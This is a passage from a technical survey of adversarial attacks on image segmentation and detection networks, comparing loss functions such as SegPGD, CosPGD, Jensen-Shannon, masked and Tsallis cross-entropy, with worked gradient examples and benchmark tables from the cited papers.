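| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The remaining 4% of mIoU is left because, for ease of implementation, Xie and colleagues did not attack pixels whose true class is background. If all 20 object classes scored zero and background kept an IoU of 0.86, the mean over 21 classes would be 4.1%. So the attack seems to have made the network mislabel nearly all object pixels, but these scores don't show whether it could also have made the network mislabel background pixels.

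The last column gives the average score over three trials in which the rows or columns of each perturbation, or both, were randomly reordered before it was added to the image. The shuffled noise contains the same numbers as the original, so it has the same largest change and the same root mean square, yet no score fell by more than half a point. The damage therefore comes from the arrangement of the values rather than the size of the noise.

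In the control, shuffling the noise breaks up its local pattern and also moves it away from the objects it was computed for. Either change could explain the recovery.

### Transfer between networks and tasks

To see how well DAG would work through a substitute model, Xie and colleagues computed the noise on one model and tested it on another. Of the many pairs they tried, the most informative are:

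| Noise computed on | Added to images for | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG | the same design, trained on a larger set | 67.09 | 16.36 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | the same design, trained on a larger set | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| FCN, VGG | DeepLab (another segmentation model), VGG | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN, VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 76.11 | 73.98 |
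| FCN, VGG | Faster R-CNN, VGG | 68.88 | 56.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | FCN, VGG | 54.87 | 43.06 |

Noise transferred better between models with the same backbone than between models doing the same task. Noise from a VGG segmentation model lowered a VGG detector's mAP by more than 12 points, while noise from a ZFNet detector lowered the mAP of the same kind of detector with a VGG backbone by only 3. Overlap between the training sets can't explain the transfer between models of the same design, because noise also transferred between two ZFNet detectors trained on separate images, lowering mAP from 56.03 to 25.40. Shared starting weights might explain part of it, since backbones usually begin with weights from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The experiments don't separate the effect of these weights from that of the design.

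Noise from one backbone barely affected another, so Xie and colleagues reasoned that perturbations for different backbones could be added without cancelling out. They summed four, from two detectors and two segmentation models, and tested the result on R-FCN, a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone that was not used to compute them. Its mAP fell from 80.20 to 64.52, compared with 73.86 under the most effective single perturbation. The test used only 110 images, and the summed noise was larger than any of the four perturbations alone.

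Later tests found similar limits. In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed DAG noise on a DeepLabv3 model with a ResNet-50 backbone. The noise cut that model's mIoU by 83%, but it cut mIoU by only 20% on a DeepLabv3+ model with ResNet-101 and 8% on an FCN with VGG. They stopped DAG after 10 iterations, well before it would normally finish, so these figures may understate how well the noise transfers. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations still transfer between detection and segmentation models with the same backbone. Modern black-box attacks use other techniques to transfer better.

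### One perturbation for every image

DAG and the pedestrian attack compute new noise for each image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, a team that included all four authors of the pedestrian attack, looked for a single perturbation that would work on images it had never been fitted to. They averaged the gradient over $m$ training images at every step:

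$$\Xi^{(t+1)} = \text{Clip}_\epsilon\Big(\Xi^{(t)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(x_k + \Xi^{(t)}),\, y_k^{\text{target}}\big)\Big)\Big)$$

Here $\Xi$ is the shared perturbation, $x_k$ is a training image and $y_k^{\text{target}}$ is the map the attacker wants for it. It was not obvious that such a perturbation would exist. The predictions for neighbouring pixels depend on largely the same part of the image, so the attacker can't choose the noise for each pixel separately.

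In one experiment the target was the same for every image: the segmentation of an arbitrary street scene from Cityscapes. After 60 steps on 2,975 training images, Metzen and colleagues added the noise to validation images and counted the pixels whose predicted label matched the target scene:

| Budget | 2/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pixels | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |

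Street scenes resemble each other, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so some of the match at the smallest budget may have existed before the attack. At 10/255, the model outputs nearly the same street for any input image. The noise has visible horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When the experimenters gave the network the noise alone as input, it produced a map much like the target. This helps answer the question left open by the shuffled control. A universal perturbation works without being fitted to the objects in a particular image, so for this kind of noise, at least, the local pattern must cause much of the effect.

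The other experiment erased pedestrians and tried to leave everything else unchanged. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so with an unweighted loss the attack mostly protected the background. It hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the rest. When each pedestrian pixel had 9,999 times the weight of a background pixel, the attack hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the rest. The same noise hid practically all pedestrian pixels in the training images, so most of the misses came from overfitting. Metzen and colleagues limited this by computing a 512 × 512 tile and repeating it across the image. They concede that the resulting segmentation maps are patchy enough to make a person suspicious. They also note that the attacker has to control the digital image precisely, which a printed pattern in the street would not allow.

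The fixed-scene noise was computed on an FCN with a VGG backbone, but it also reduced the IoU of PSPNet, a different segmentation network, from 75.8% to 8.8%. However, PSPNet's output did not match the chosen street, with an IoU of only 9.5% against the target map. The noise did far more damage across architectures than DAG's did, but Metzen and colleagues allowed every colour value to change by up to 10 levels, while DAG's average change was under one level.

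### Leaving fooled pixels alone

Xie and colleagues justified dropping fooled pixels and proposals mainly as a way to save computation. Metzen and colleagues used a similar rule to reduce the conflict between pixels that share one perturbation. Suppose nine pixels are already wrong, and raising a certain red value would make each slightly more wrong, with a gradient of 1 each. A tenth pixel is still correct, and lowering the red value would push it toward a wrong label, with a gradient of −3. The sum over all ten is +6, so the red value rises and the tenth pixel stays correct. Without the nine, the sum is −3, so the red value falls and the tenth pixel moves toward a wrong label.

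Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the model predicts the desired label with a confidence above 0.75. DAG drops a pixel as soon as its label flips. The top logits may be almost tied at that point, so the next step can easily flip the label back. Waiting for a confidence of 0.75 gives the pixel a safety margin but uses more of the perturbation on pixels that are already misclassified. Neither paper compares the attack with and without its rule, so the size of the benefit remained unknown. Later attacks, including the one by Croce and colleagues, returned to the idea.

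## Why is the training loss a weak guide for attacking segmentation?

The standard attack on segmentation runs PGD on the cross-entropy summed over all pixels, the same loss that trains the network. Most of this loss's gradient comes from pixels that the attack has already made the network misclassify. DAG, an earlier attack, avoided this by dropping pixels from its loss as soon as the network misclassified them.

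### Which pixels supply the gradient

Croce and colleagues write the gradient that PGD follows as a sum over pixels $a$ and classes $k$:

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{a,k}}\, \nabla_x u_{a,k}$$

The factor $\nabla_x u_{a,k}$ depends only on the network and measures how strongly each colour value affects one logit. The factor $\partial L / \partial u_{a,k}$ comes from the loss and determines how much the pixel contributes to the gradient. For cross-entropy, this second factor equals $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class.

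The road pixel with logits of 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for person has loss derivatives of −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. After an attack has moved the logits to 3, 3.1 and 1, the label is wrong and the derivatives are −0.55, 0.49 and 0.06. Their norm, the square root of their summed squares, has risen from 0.20 to 0.74, so the pixel has almost four times as much weight in the gradient after its label flips as it did before the attack.

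Croce and colleagues show that this holds in general by bounding the norm in terms of the true-class probability $p$:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

The correct class contributes exactly $(1-p)^2$ to the squared norm. The wrong classes share the remaining probability, $1-p$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally, which gives the lower bound. Both bounds rise as $p$ falls. The upper bound is loose. The sum is largest when a single wrong class takes all of $1-p$, so the norm can't exceed $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. With 21 classes, the norm lies between $1.02\,(1-p)$ and $1.41\,(1-p)$.

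With two classes, the lower bound is exact and the norm is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$:

| True-class probability | Label | Cross-entropy | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | correct | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9 | correct | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.49 | wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | wrong | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | wrong | 9.21 | 1.41 |

A fooled pixel with $p = 0.01$ pulls about ten times harder than a correct pixel with $p = 0.9$, assuming that the colour values affect the logits of both equally. Suppose raising a red value would make this fooled pixel more wrong, while lowering it would push nine correct pixels, each with $p = 0.9$, towards a wrong label. The fooled pixel contributes 1.40 and the nine correct pixels contribute −1.27 in total, so PGD raises the red value. Even a pixel with $p = 0.0001$ still pulls at full strength, although its label is already wrong.

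The training loss is misleading because PGD can raise it a good deal without changing any labels. Lowering the true-class probability of an already misclassified pixel from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.30 to the summed loss. Lowering that of a correctly classified pixel from 0.9 to 0.49, which flips its label, adds only 0.61. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked both groups of pixels while attacking an adversarially trained PSPNet, and found that the misclassified pixels made up most of the total loss.

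### Why this does no harm in classification

Training with cross-entropy makes the largest corrections on the examples the network gets most wrong, which are the ones that need correcting. An attacker maximizes the same loss, so the largest gradients still come from errors, where the attack has already succeeded. Croce and colleagues point out that a gradient that vanishes on confident errors is useful for attacking segmentation but would be undesirable in image classification, because it would make those errors very hard to change. They also tried their own attack losses in adversarial training and got no improvement over cross-entropy.

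An attack on a classifier has only one prediction to change, so misclassified pixels don't compete with correctly classified ones. With two classes, the loss gradient is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, times a direction that doesn't depend on the loss. PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, so its step is the same size at $p = 0.999$ as at $p = 0.9$, even though the gradient is a hundred times smaller. The attack succeeds once the label flips, so it doesn't matter if further steps only raise the loss.

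In segmentation, an attack step is wasted if it raises the loss without making the model misclassify more pixels, so Gu and colleagues measure an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss.

### How weak attacks made models look robust

Early evaluations of segmentation models used cross-entropy and very few attack steps. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) used either a single FGSM step or a short run, with 10 iterations for a budget of 8/255, and recommended some networks for their "inherent robustness". According to Matyasko and colleagues, early work of this kind created the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. The 2017 paper's recommendation was narrower, since it was based on comparisons among segmentation networks.

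Gu and colleagues describe a related belief that segmentation models naturally resist black-box attacks that use a substitute model. Poor transfer of DAG's noise between different networks had suggested this, but attacks with better transfer later disproved it.

The number of iterations alone can change the verdict on a model. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet that they had adversarially trained on Cityscapes, using PGD with cross-entropy throughout:

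| Iterations | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU (%) | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |

A tester who stopped after 10 iterations would have reported more than seven times the mIoU that remained after 100. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, also found that many iterations are essential. They recommend testing each model with several different attacks, because some models that earlier work had claimed were robust were not.

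Running more iterations takes more compute, and part of each step still goes to pixels that are already misclassified. A better loss would direct more of each step to the pixels the model still classifies correctly.

### SegPGD: shifting weight back to fooled pixels

Gu and colleagues split the cross-entropy into two parts. Let $C_t$ be the set of pixels that the model labels correctly at iteration $t$, $W_t$ the set that it labels wrongly, $N$ the number of pixels and $T$ the total number of iterations. With $L_a$ for the cross-entropy of pixel $a$, the SegPGD loss is

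$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{N} \sum_{a \in C_t} L_a + \frac{\lambda(t)}{N} \sum_{a \in W_t} L_a, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

The attack re-sorts the pixels into the two sets at every iteration and is otherwise ordinary PGD. In a 20-iteration attack, $\lambda$ is 0 at the first iteration, so only correct pixels contribute to the loss. At the 11th iteration, $\lambda$ is 0.25, which gives a correct pixel three times the weight of a wrong one. At the last iteration, $\lambda$ is 0.475, and the weights are nearly equal.

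Keeping $\lambda$ at 0 would give DAG's rule, and Gu and colleagues treat DAG as a special case of their attack, apart from minor differences. The attack would then share DAG's weakness that fooled pixels can become correctly classified again. This matters more as the attack goes on, because there are more fooled pixels to lose. A small constant $\lambda$ has the same problem.

Work on the previous attacks had not tested whether such rules help. Gu and colleagues compared their schedule with equal weights and with $\lambda$ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their schedule lowered mIoU the most. Two curved schedules that also rise from 0 towards one half worked about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape seems unimportant.

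Returning weight to fooled pixels also brings back some of the original imbalance. In the two-pixel example, the correct pixel pulls with a strength of $(1-\lambda) \times 0.14$ and the fooled one with $\lambda \times 1.40$. These are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.09, which a 100-iteration attack passes at iteration 20. After that, the fooled pixel again pulls harder than the correct one, but by less than under plain cross-entropy.

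The one-step version tests the idea most directly, because with a single iteration $\lambda$ is 0 and the attack is just FGSM without the pixels that the model mislabels on the clean image. An ordinary PSPNet on PASCAL VOC has a clean mIoU of 76.64%. FGSM lowers it to 36.76%, and leaving out those pixels lowers it to 30.80%, so including them weakens FGSM by about six points. The difference is smaller on an adversarially trained PSPNet, where mIoU is 55.33% under FGSM and 53.98% without those pixels.

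Gu and colleagues also compared PGD and SegPGD over 100 iterations, with a budget of 8/255, on PSPNets that they had adversarially trained on PASCAL VOC. The scores are mIoU in percent:

| Attack used in training | After PGD | After SegPGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 iterations | 13.89 | 9.67 |
| SegPGD, 3 iterations | 14.49 | 10.34 |
| PGD, 7 iterations | 16.97 | 16.20 |
| SegPGD, 7 iterations | 19.23 | 17.03 |

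SegPGD did more damage to all four models, but the gain ranged from less than one point to 4.2 points. The paper's "convergence analysis" is an informal argument that SegPGD fools more pixels in the first step if pixels misclassified before the attack stay wrong. It gives no rate of convergence, so the case for SegPGD rests on the experiments.

### CosPGD: a continuous weight for each pixel

SegPGD changes a pixel's weight abruptly when its predicted label flips. With two classes, pixels with $p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.49$ have nearly the same predictions, but at the first iteration SegPGD gives the first full weight and the second none. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, argue that these jumps can make the gradient change direction between iterations and slow the attack down. They also object to the schedule because it gradually turns SegPGD back into PGD as $\lambda$ approaches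 one half.

Their attack, CosPGD, multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the label:

$$L = \sum_a \cos\big(\text{softmax}(u_a),\, e_{y_a}\big)\, L_a, \qquad \cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

Here $e_{y_a}$ is the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Multiplying by it picks out the true-class probability, so the weight of a pixel is simply

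$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

The road pixel has a weight of 0.99 before the attack and 0.67 just after its predicted label changes to pavement. That is still enough to push the pixel further from the boundary, and the weight then decreases gradually as $p$ falls, so no schedule is necessary.

In the two-pixel example, the correct pixel gets a weight of 0.99 and the fooled one 0.01. If the attacker treats these weights as constants when computing the gradient, the pulls become 0.14 and 0.014. This reverses the ratio, so the correct pixel's pull is now ten times stronger. But the weighting doesn't help with pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence. With two classes, the pull is strongest at $p = 0.5$, and it is no stronger at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.01$.

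The paper's formula places the weight inside the gradient, so an attacker who follows it literally would differentiate the product of the weight and the cross-entropy. With two classes, this product peaks at $p \approx 0.42$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches zero. The attack would therefore push a pixel with $p = 0.01$ back up towards 0.42, where its label would still be wrong, but only by a small margin. Treating the weight as a constant avoids this.

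Agnihotri and colleagues tested the claim about stability by recording the gradients over 100 iterations on a DeepLabV3 network. The change from one iteration to the next grew under SegPGD and stayed steady under CosPGD, which also had fewer changes in gradient direction. They then compared the damage on PASCAL VOC, with the same budget of 8/255 and step size of 0.01 for each attack. The clean mIoU of DeepLabV3 was 76.17%, and the attacks reduced it as follows:

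| Iterations | 3 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.69 | 7.02 | 6.79 | 7.01 |
| SegPGD | 6.76 | 3.84 | 2.69 | 2.15 |
| CosPGD | 4.44 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

PGD made no progress between 10 and 100 iterations. Adapting the step size helped only a little, since APGD with cross-entropy still left an mIoU of 5.14% after 100 iterations. A tester who used only these two attacks could have mistaken the remaining few points of mIoU for real robustness.

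The example images suggest where those points come from. PGD and SegPGD gave most of the image a single label that was correct for one region, and that region's label did not change. For instance, if an attack gets a whole picture labelled "grass", the real grass is still labelled correctly. CosPGD changed the label in that region as well.

Even with a better loss, a short attack can rank two models wrongly. After three iterations of CosPGD, Agnihotri and colleagues report 4.44% for DeepLabV3 and 7.03% for PSPNet. The order reverses only by the tenth iteration, later than under SegPGD. These results contradict their claim that CosPGD, unlike SegPGD, reveals even after a few iterations that DeepLabV3 is more robust than PSPNet.

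The size of CosPGD's advantage also depends on whether its formula uses a softmax or a sigmoid. Croce and colleagues had no released code, and their re-implementation replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an attack raises the pavement logit of the road pixel from 2 to 9 and leaves the others at 4 and 1. The softmax weight falls from 0.99 to 0.007, but the sigmoid weight falls only from 0.65 to 0.62, so the fooled pixel keeps nearly all its influence. Agnihotri and colleagues ran both versions for 300 iterations on one of Croce and colleagues' robust models, with a budget of 12/255. The softmax version reduced mIoU to 12.66%, and the sigmoid version reduced it to 21.09%. Results for "CosPGD" in different papers may therefore describe attacks of quite different strength. Plain cross-entropy does poorly regardless, and it came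 last on average when Matyasko and colleagues tested six losses with the same search method.

### Tasks without right and wrong pixels

SegPGD depends on whether each pixel is classified correctly, so it doesn't apply directly to tasks with continuous outputs, such as optical flow. An optical flow model compares two video frames and estimates how far each pixel has moved horizontally and vertically. The usual measure of error is the distance between the estimated and true movement, averaged over pixels.

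CosPGD extends to this task by applying softmax to both the predicted movement and the reference, then taking the cosine similarity of the results. A targeted attack lowers the loss instead of raising it and weights each pixel by one minus the similarity, so pixels that already match the target count least.

Softmax suits movements poorly because it depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Suppose the target is no movement, (0, 0), and the model predicts (5, 5). Softmax turns both into (0.5, 0.5), so the similarity is 1 and the pixel gets a weight of zero, although its prediction is about seven pixels from the target.

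CosPGD still beat PGD in the targeted tests. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT, an optical flow network, on the KITTI 2015 driving scenes, trying to make every pixel appear motionless. The table gives the average distance from this target, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Iterations | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.7 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| CosPGD | 20.6 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

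The two attacks perform equally well at first, and CosPGD does better once many pixels are close to the target. CosPGD did not outperform PCFA, an attack designed for optical flow, when both had the same limit on the L2 norm of the perturbation.

In untargeted attacks on optical flow, CosPGD and PGD caused about the same average error. Agnihotri and colleagues explain that an attacker can raise this average equally well by changing all the estimates slightly or a few of them drastically. PGD therefore loses little by concentrating on a few pixels, whereas in segmentation, increasing the loss on a pixel that is already misclassified does no further damage.

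## Which losses and search schedules attack segmentation best?

SegPGD and CosPGD keep cross-entropy and multiply each pixel's gradient by a weight that favours pixels the model still labels correctly. Most newer losses work the same way, although their formulas look quite different. If a loss $L(p)$ depends only on a pixel's true-class probability, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_u L = w(p)\,\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad w(p) = -p\,L'(p)$$

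Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $L'(p)$ is the derivative of the new loss. Any such loss that falls as $p$ rises pushes the pixel's logits in the same direction as cross-entropy, and only changes how much that pixel counts relative to the others.

Only the relative sizes of the pixels' gradients matter, because PGD discards the gradient's overall scale. In the earlier two-class example, cross-entropy gives the correct pixel ($p = 0.9$) a gradient of size 0.14 and the fooled pixel ($p = 0.01$) a gradient of size 1.40.

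### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, the first version of *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, replace cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, $e_y$ the one-hot label and $m$ the average of the two, the loss is

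$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(e_y\,\|\,m)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. It can grow without limit when the distributions hardly overlap. The Jensen-Shannon loss instead compares each distribution with the average of the two, so its value at a pixel never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

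Because the Jensen-Shannon loss is bounded, making a misclassified pixel more wrong increases it very little. Lowering such a pixel's true-class probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.02 to the loss, while flipping a correct pixel by lowering that probability from 0.9 to 0.49 adds 0.19. Cross-entropy increases more from the first change than from the second, even though the first flips no pixel.

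The weight on the cross-entropy gradient is

$$w(p) = \frac{p}{2}\,\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

which falls to zero as $p$ does. In the two-pixel example, the correct pixel has a pull of 0.048 and the fooled one 0.032. The correct pixel now counts more, but only by a factor of 1.5. With two classes the pull is strongest at about $p = 0.32$, where the label is already wrong, so the loss still spends effort on pixels that have just flipped. That effort isn't all wasted, because it moves them further from the boundary and makes them less likely to flip back.

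Croce and colleagues also used this divergence in targeted attacks that turned whole label maps into "grass" or "sky". Here the attacker minimises the divergence from the target label, and $p$ is the probability of the target class. The gradient fades where that probability is close to zero, even though those pixels are furthest from the target. The attack still worked on an ordinary model, but if it fails on another model, testers should try a different loss before calling that model robust.

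### Masked cross-entropy

A blunter remedy is to remove fooled pixels from the loss altogether:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y]\; L_{\text{CE}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\hat y = y]$ is 1 if the predicted label $\hat y$ is correct and 0 otherwise. In the two-pixel example, the pulls are 0.14 and 0. DAG uses the same rule, as does SegPGD if $\lambda$ stays at 0.

The attack can oscillate. Suppose raising a red value makes the model misclassify pixel A, and lowering it makes the model misclassify pixel B. While only A is misclassified, the gradient comes from B alone, so the attack lowers the red value, which makes B wrong and A correct again. The next step reverses this change. The attack can repeat this cycle for many iterations without finding a change to some other colour value that might have made both pixels wrong.

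Masking also interferes with APGD, which uses changes in the loss to determine when to shorten its steps. With two classes, a pixel that moves from $p = 0.51$ to $p = 0.49$ changes from a masked loss of 0.67 to zero, so the total loss falls when the attack succeeds on that pixel. Croce and colleagues avoid this by applying the mask only when they compute the gradient. APGD's step schedule still depends on the unmasked cross-entropy, which is biased towards badly misclassified pixels.

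They tried one more masked loss, the "spherical" loss, which avoids softmax, whose probabilities leave almost no gradient on very confident pixels. It divides the correct logit by the length of the whole logit vector, $u_y / \|u\|_2$, and the attack minimizes this ratio. If the road pixel's logits were 14, 2 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1, its cross-entropy gradient would shrink by a factor of about 19,000, but its spherical-loss gradient would shrink only by a factor of ten.

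The budget decides which of these losses does the most damage. Croce and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model on PASCAL VOC, a UPerNet segmentation network with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, using the same 300-iteration search each time. The model labels 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean images, and the table gives the percentage that remained correct:

| Budget | SegPGD loss | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | Masked spherical |
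|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| 8/255 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| 12/255 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 38.1 |
| 16/255 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Masked cross-entropy is slightly worse than SegPGD at the two smaller budgets and clearly better at the two larger ones. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a rising $\lambda$ beat a fixed $\lambda$ of 0 at 8/255. A likely reason is that a small budget only just flips many pixels, so they flip back easily unless the attack keeps working on them. A large budget pushes fooled pixels well past the boundary, so the attack can ignore them. The spherical loss follows the same pattern more strongly, as it is the weakest of the four at 4/255 and nearly matches the best at 16/255.

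### Weighting rare classes

Masked cross-entropy treats every correct pixel of equal confidence alike, which suits an attacker who wants to lower pixel accuracy. For mIoU, Croce and colleagues divide each pixel's masked loss by the size of its class:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\;\mathbb{1}[\hat y = y]\; L_{\text{CE}}$$

This is the differentiable form of their upper bound on mIoU, up to a constant. In the earlier example, a traffic-light pixel has 200 times the weight of a road pixel, so even at $p = 0.999$ its relative pull would be 0.28, twice that of a road pixel at $p = 0.9$.

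On the robust VOC model, the two masked losses compare as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Budget | Plain: accuracy | Plain: mIoU | Balanced: accuracy | Balanced: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 69.0 |
| 8/255 | 73.8 | 40.8 | 77.5 | 38.1 |
| 12/255 | 31.5 | 10.2 | 36.9 | 6.6 |

At 8/255 and 12/255, the balanced attack leaves more pixels correct but lowers mIoU further, as the bound predicts. A tester who selected attacks by pixel accuracy would therefore discard the one that lowers mIoU more.

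At 4/255 the balanced loss is worse on both measures. Its weights depend only on class size, so at a small budget the attack may direct most of each step at rare-class pixels that it can't flip. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it describes mIoU after the true positives have fallen, and here most of them remain.

### Tsallis cross-entropy

Each loss above fixes its preference for certain confidence levels in advance. Matyasko and colleagues make it adjustable with the Tsallis cross-entropy, which has a parameter $q$:

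$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ it is $1 - p$, the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes. For any $q$ below 1, the loss can't exceed $1/(1-q)$.

The derivative of $L_q$ is $-p^{-q}$, so the weight on the cross-entropy gradient is

$$w(p) = p^{\,1-q}$$

In the two-pixel example with $q = 0$, the correct pixel has a pull of 0.127, about nine times the fooled pixel's 0.014. With $q = 0.5$, the pulls are nearly equal, at 0.134 and 0.140. With $q = -2$, the fooled pixel's pull falls to about a millionth, so it has practically no effect on the next step.

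The parameter also controls which of the remaining pixels count most. Multiplying the weight by the lower bound on the cross-entropy gradient gives a quantity proportional to $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero,

$$\frac{1-q}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

This is the exact peak with two classes and an approximation with more. At $q = 0$ the peak is at 0.5, the boundary between right and wrong with two classes. Negative values of $q$ move the peak to pixels that the model labels correctly with some confidence.

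Since $p^{1-q}$ is at most 1 for $q$ below 1, changing $q$ cannot raise the pull of a very confident pixel above its cross-entropy value. At $p = 0.999$, the pull is about 0.0014 for every setting used here. Lowering $q$ increases such a pixel's relative influence only by weakening the pull of other pixels.

Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of $q$ on the robust VOC model. The percentages of pixels still correct were:

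| $q$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at $p$ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| 8/255 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| 12/255 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 52.4 |

The best value of $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0 to −1 as the budget grows. The same happens with a robust Segmenter, a transformer network, on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. With a larger budget, attacks do better by targeting more confident pixels. Cityscapes doesn't follow this pattern: the value that lowered accuracy most was −2 at the smallest budget and −1 at the two larger ones, while $q = 0$ gave the lowest mIoU at two of the three budgets. Ordinary cross-entropy, at $q = 1$, was never the best, though at 4/255 on VOC it did better than any negative value.

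Different values of $q$ also work best on different images. Running the attack with several values and keeping the most damaging result for each image left 27.2% of pixels correct at 12/255, compared with 31.5% for the best single value. But this multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

To get some of that benefit from one run, Matyasko and colleagues change $q$ during the attack, which they call TsallisPGD. They tried six linear schedules on validation images, starting at −3, −2 or −1 and ending at 0.5 or 1, and chose the sweep from −2 to 1 for everything else. The peak starts at $p = 0.75$ and moves to 0.6 by the halfway point, when $q$ is −0.5. The last steps are nearly plain cross-entropy, so fooled pixels regain their weight, as they do late in SegPGD.

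### EroSeg: beginning with the uncertain pixels

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, go through the pixels in the opposite order. Their attack, EroSeg, first selects pixels that the model labels correctly with a confidence below 0.8. It then raises the threshold at each iteration $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1 - 0.8)\,e^{-0.8\,t}$$

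The attack applies cross-entropy to the selected pixels, weighting each object pixel by 0.7 and each background pixel by 0.3.

The arguments for the other losses assume that pixels compete for a shared perturbation, whereas Song and colleagues argue from the way pixels support one another's predictions. A segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to correct a doubtful prediction, so a confidently classified pixel in the middle of a road is hard to change while everything around it still looks like road. The model is less certain about pixels at object edges or in complicated textures. If the attack flips those first, their neighbours lose some of that support, and the errors can spread inwards.

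Two experiments motivated the design. Attacking only correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 did very little, and attacking only the objects did more damage than attacking the whole image. Both results have simpler explanations. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, so it vanishes at a confidence of 1 whether or not the surroundings help. mIoU on VOC averages IoU over 20 object classes and one background class, so favouring objects lowers the score for much the same reason as class balancing does.

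The threshold also rises quickly, reaching 0.91 after one iteration, 0.98 after three and 0.9999 after ten. From then on, the attack includes nearly every correctly classified pixel, and EroSeg is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. Any benefit from the order in which pixels are added must come from the first few steps.

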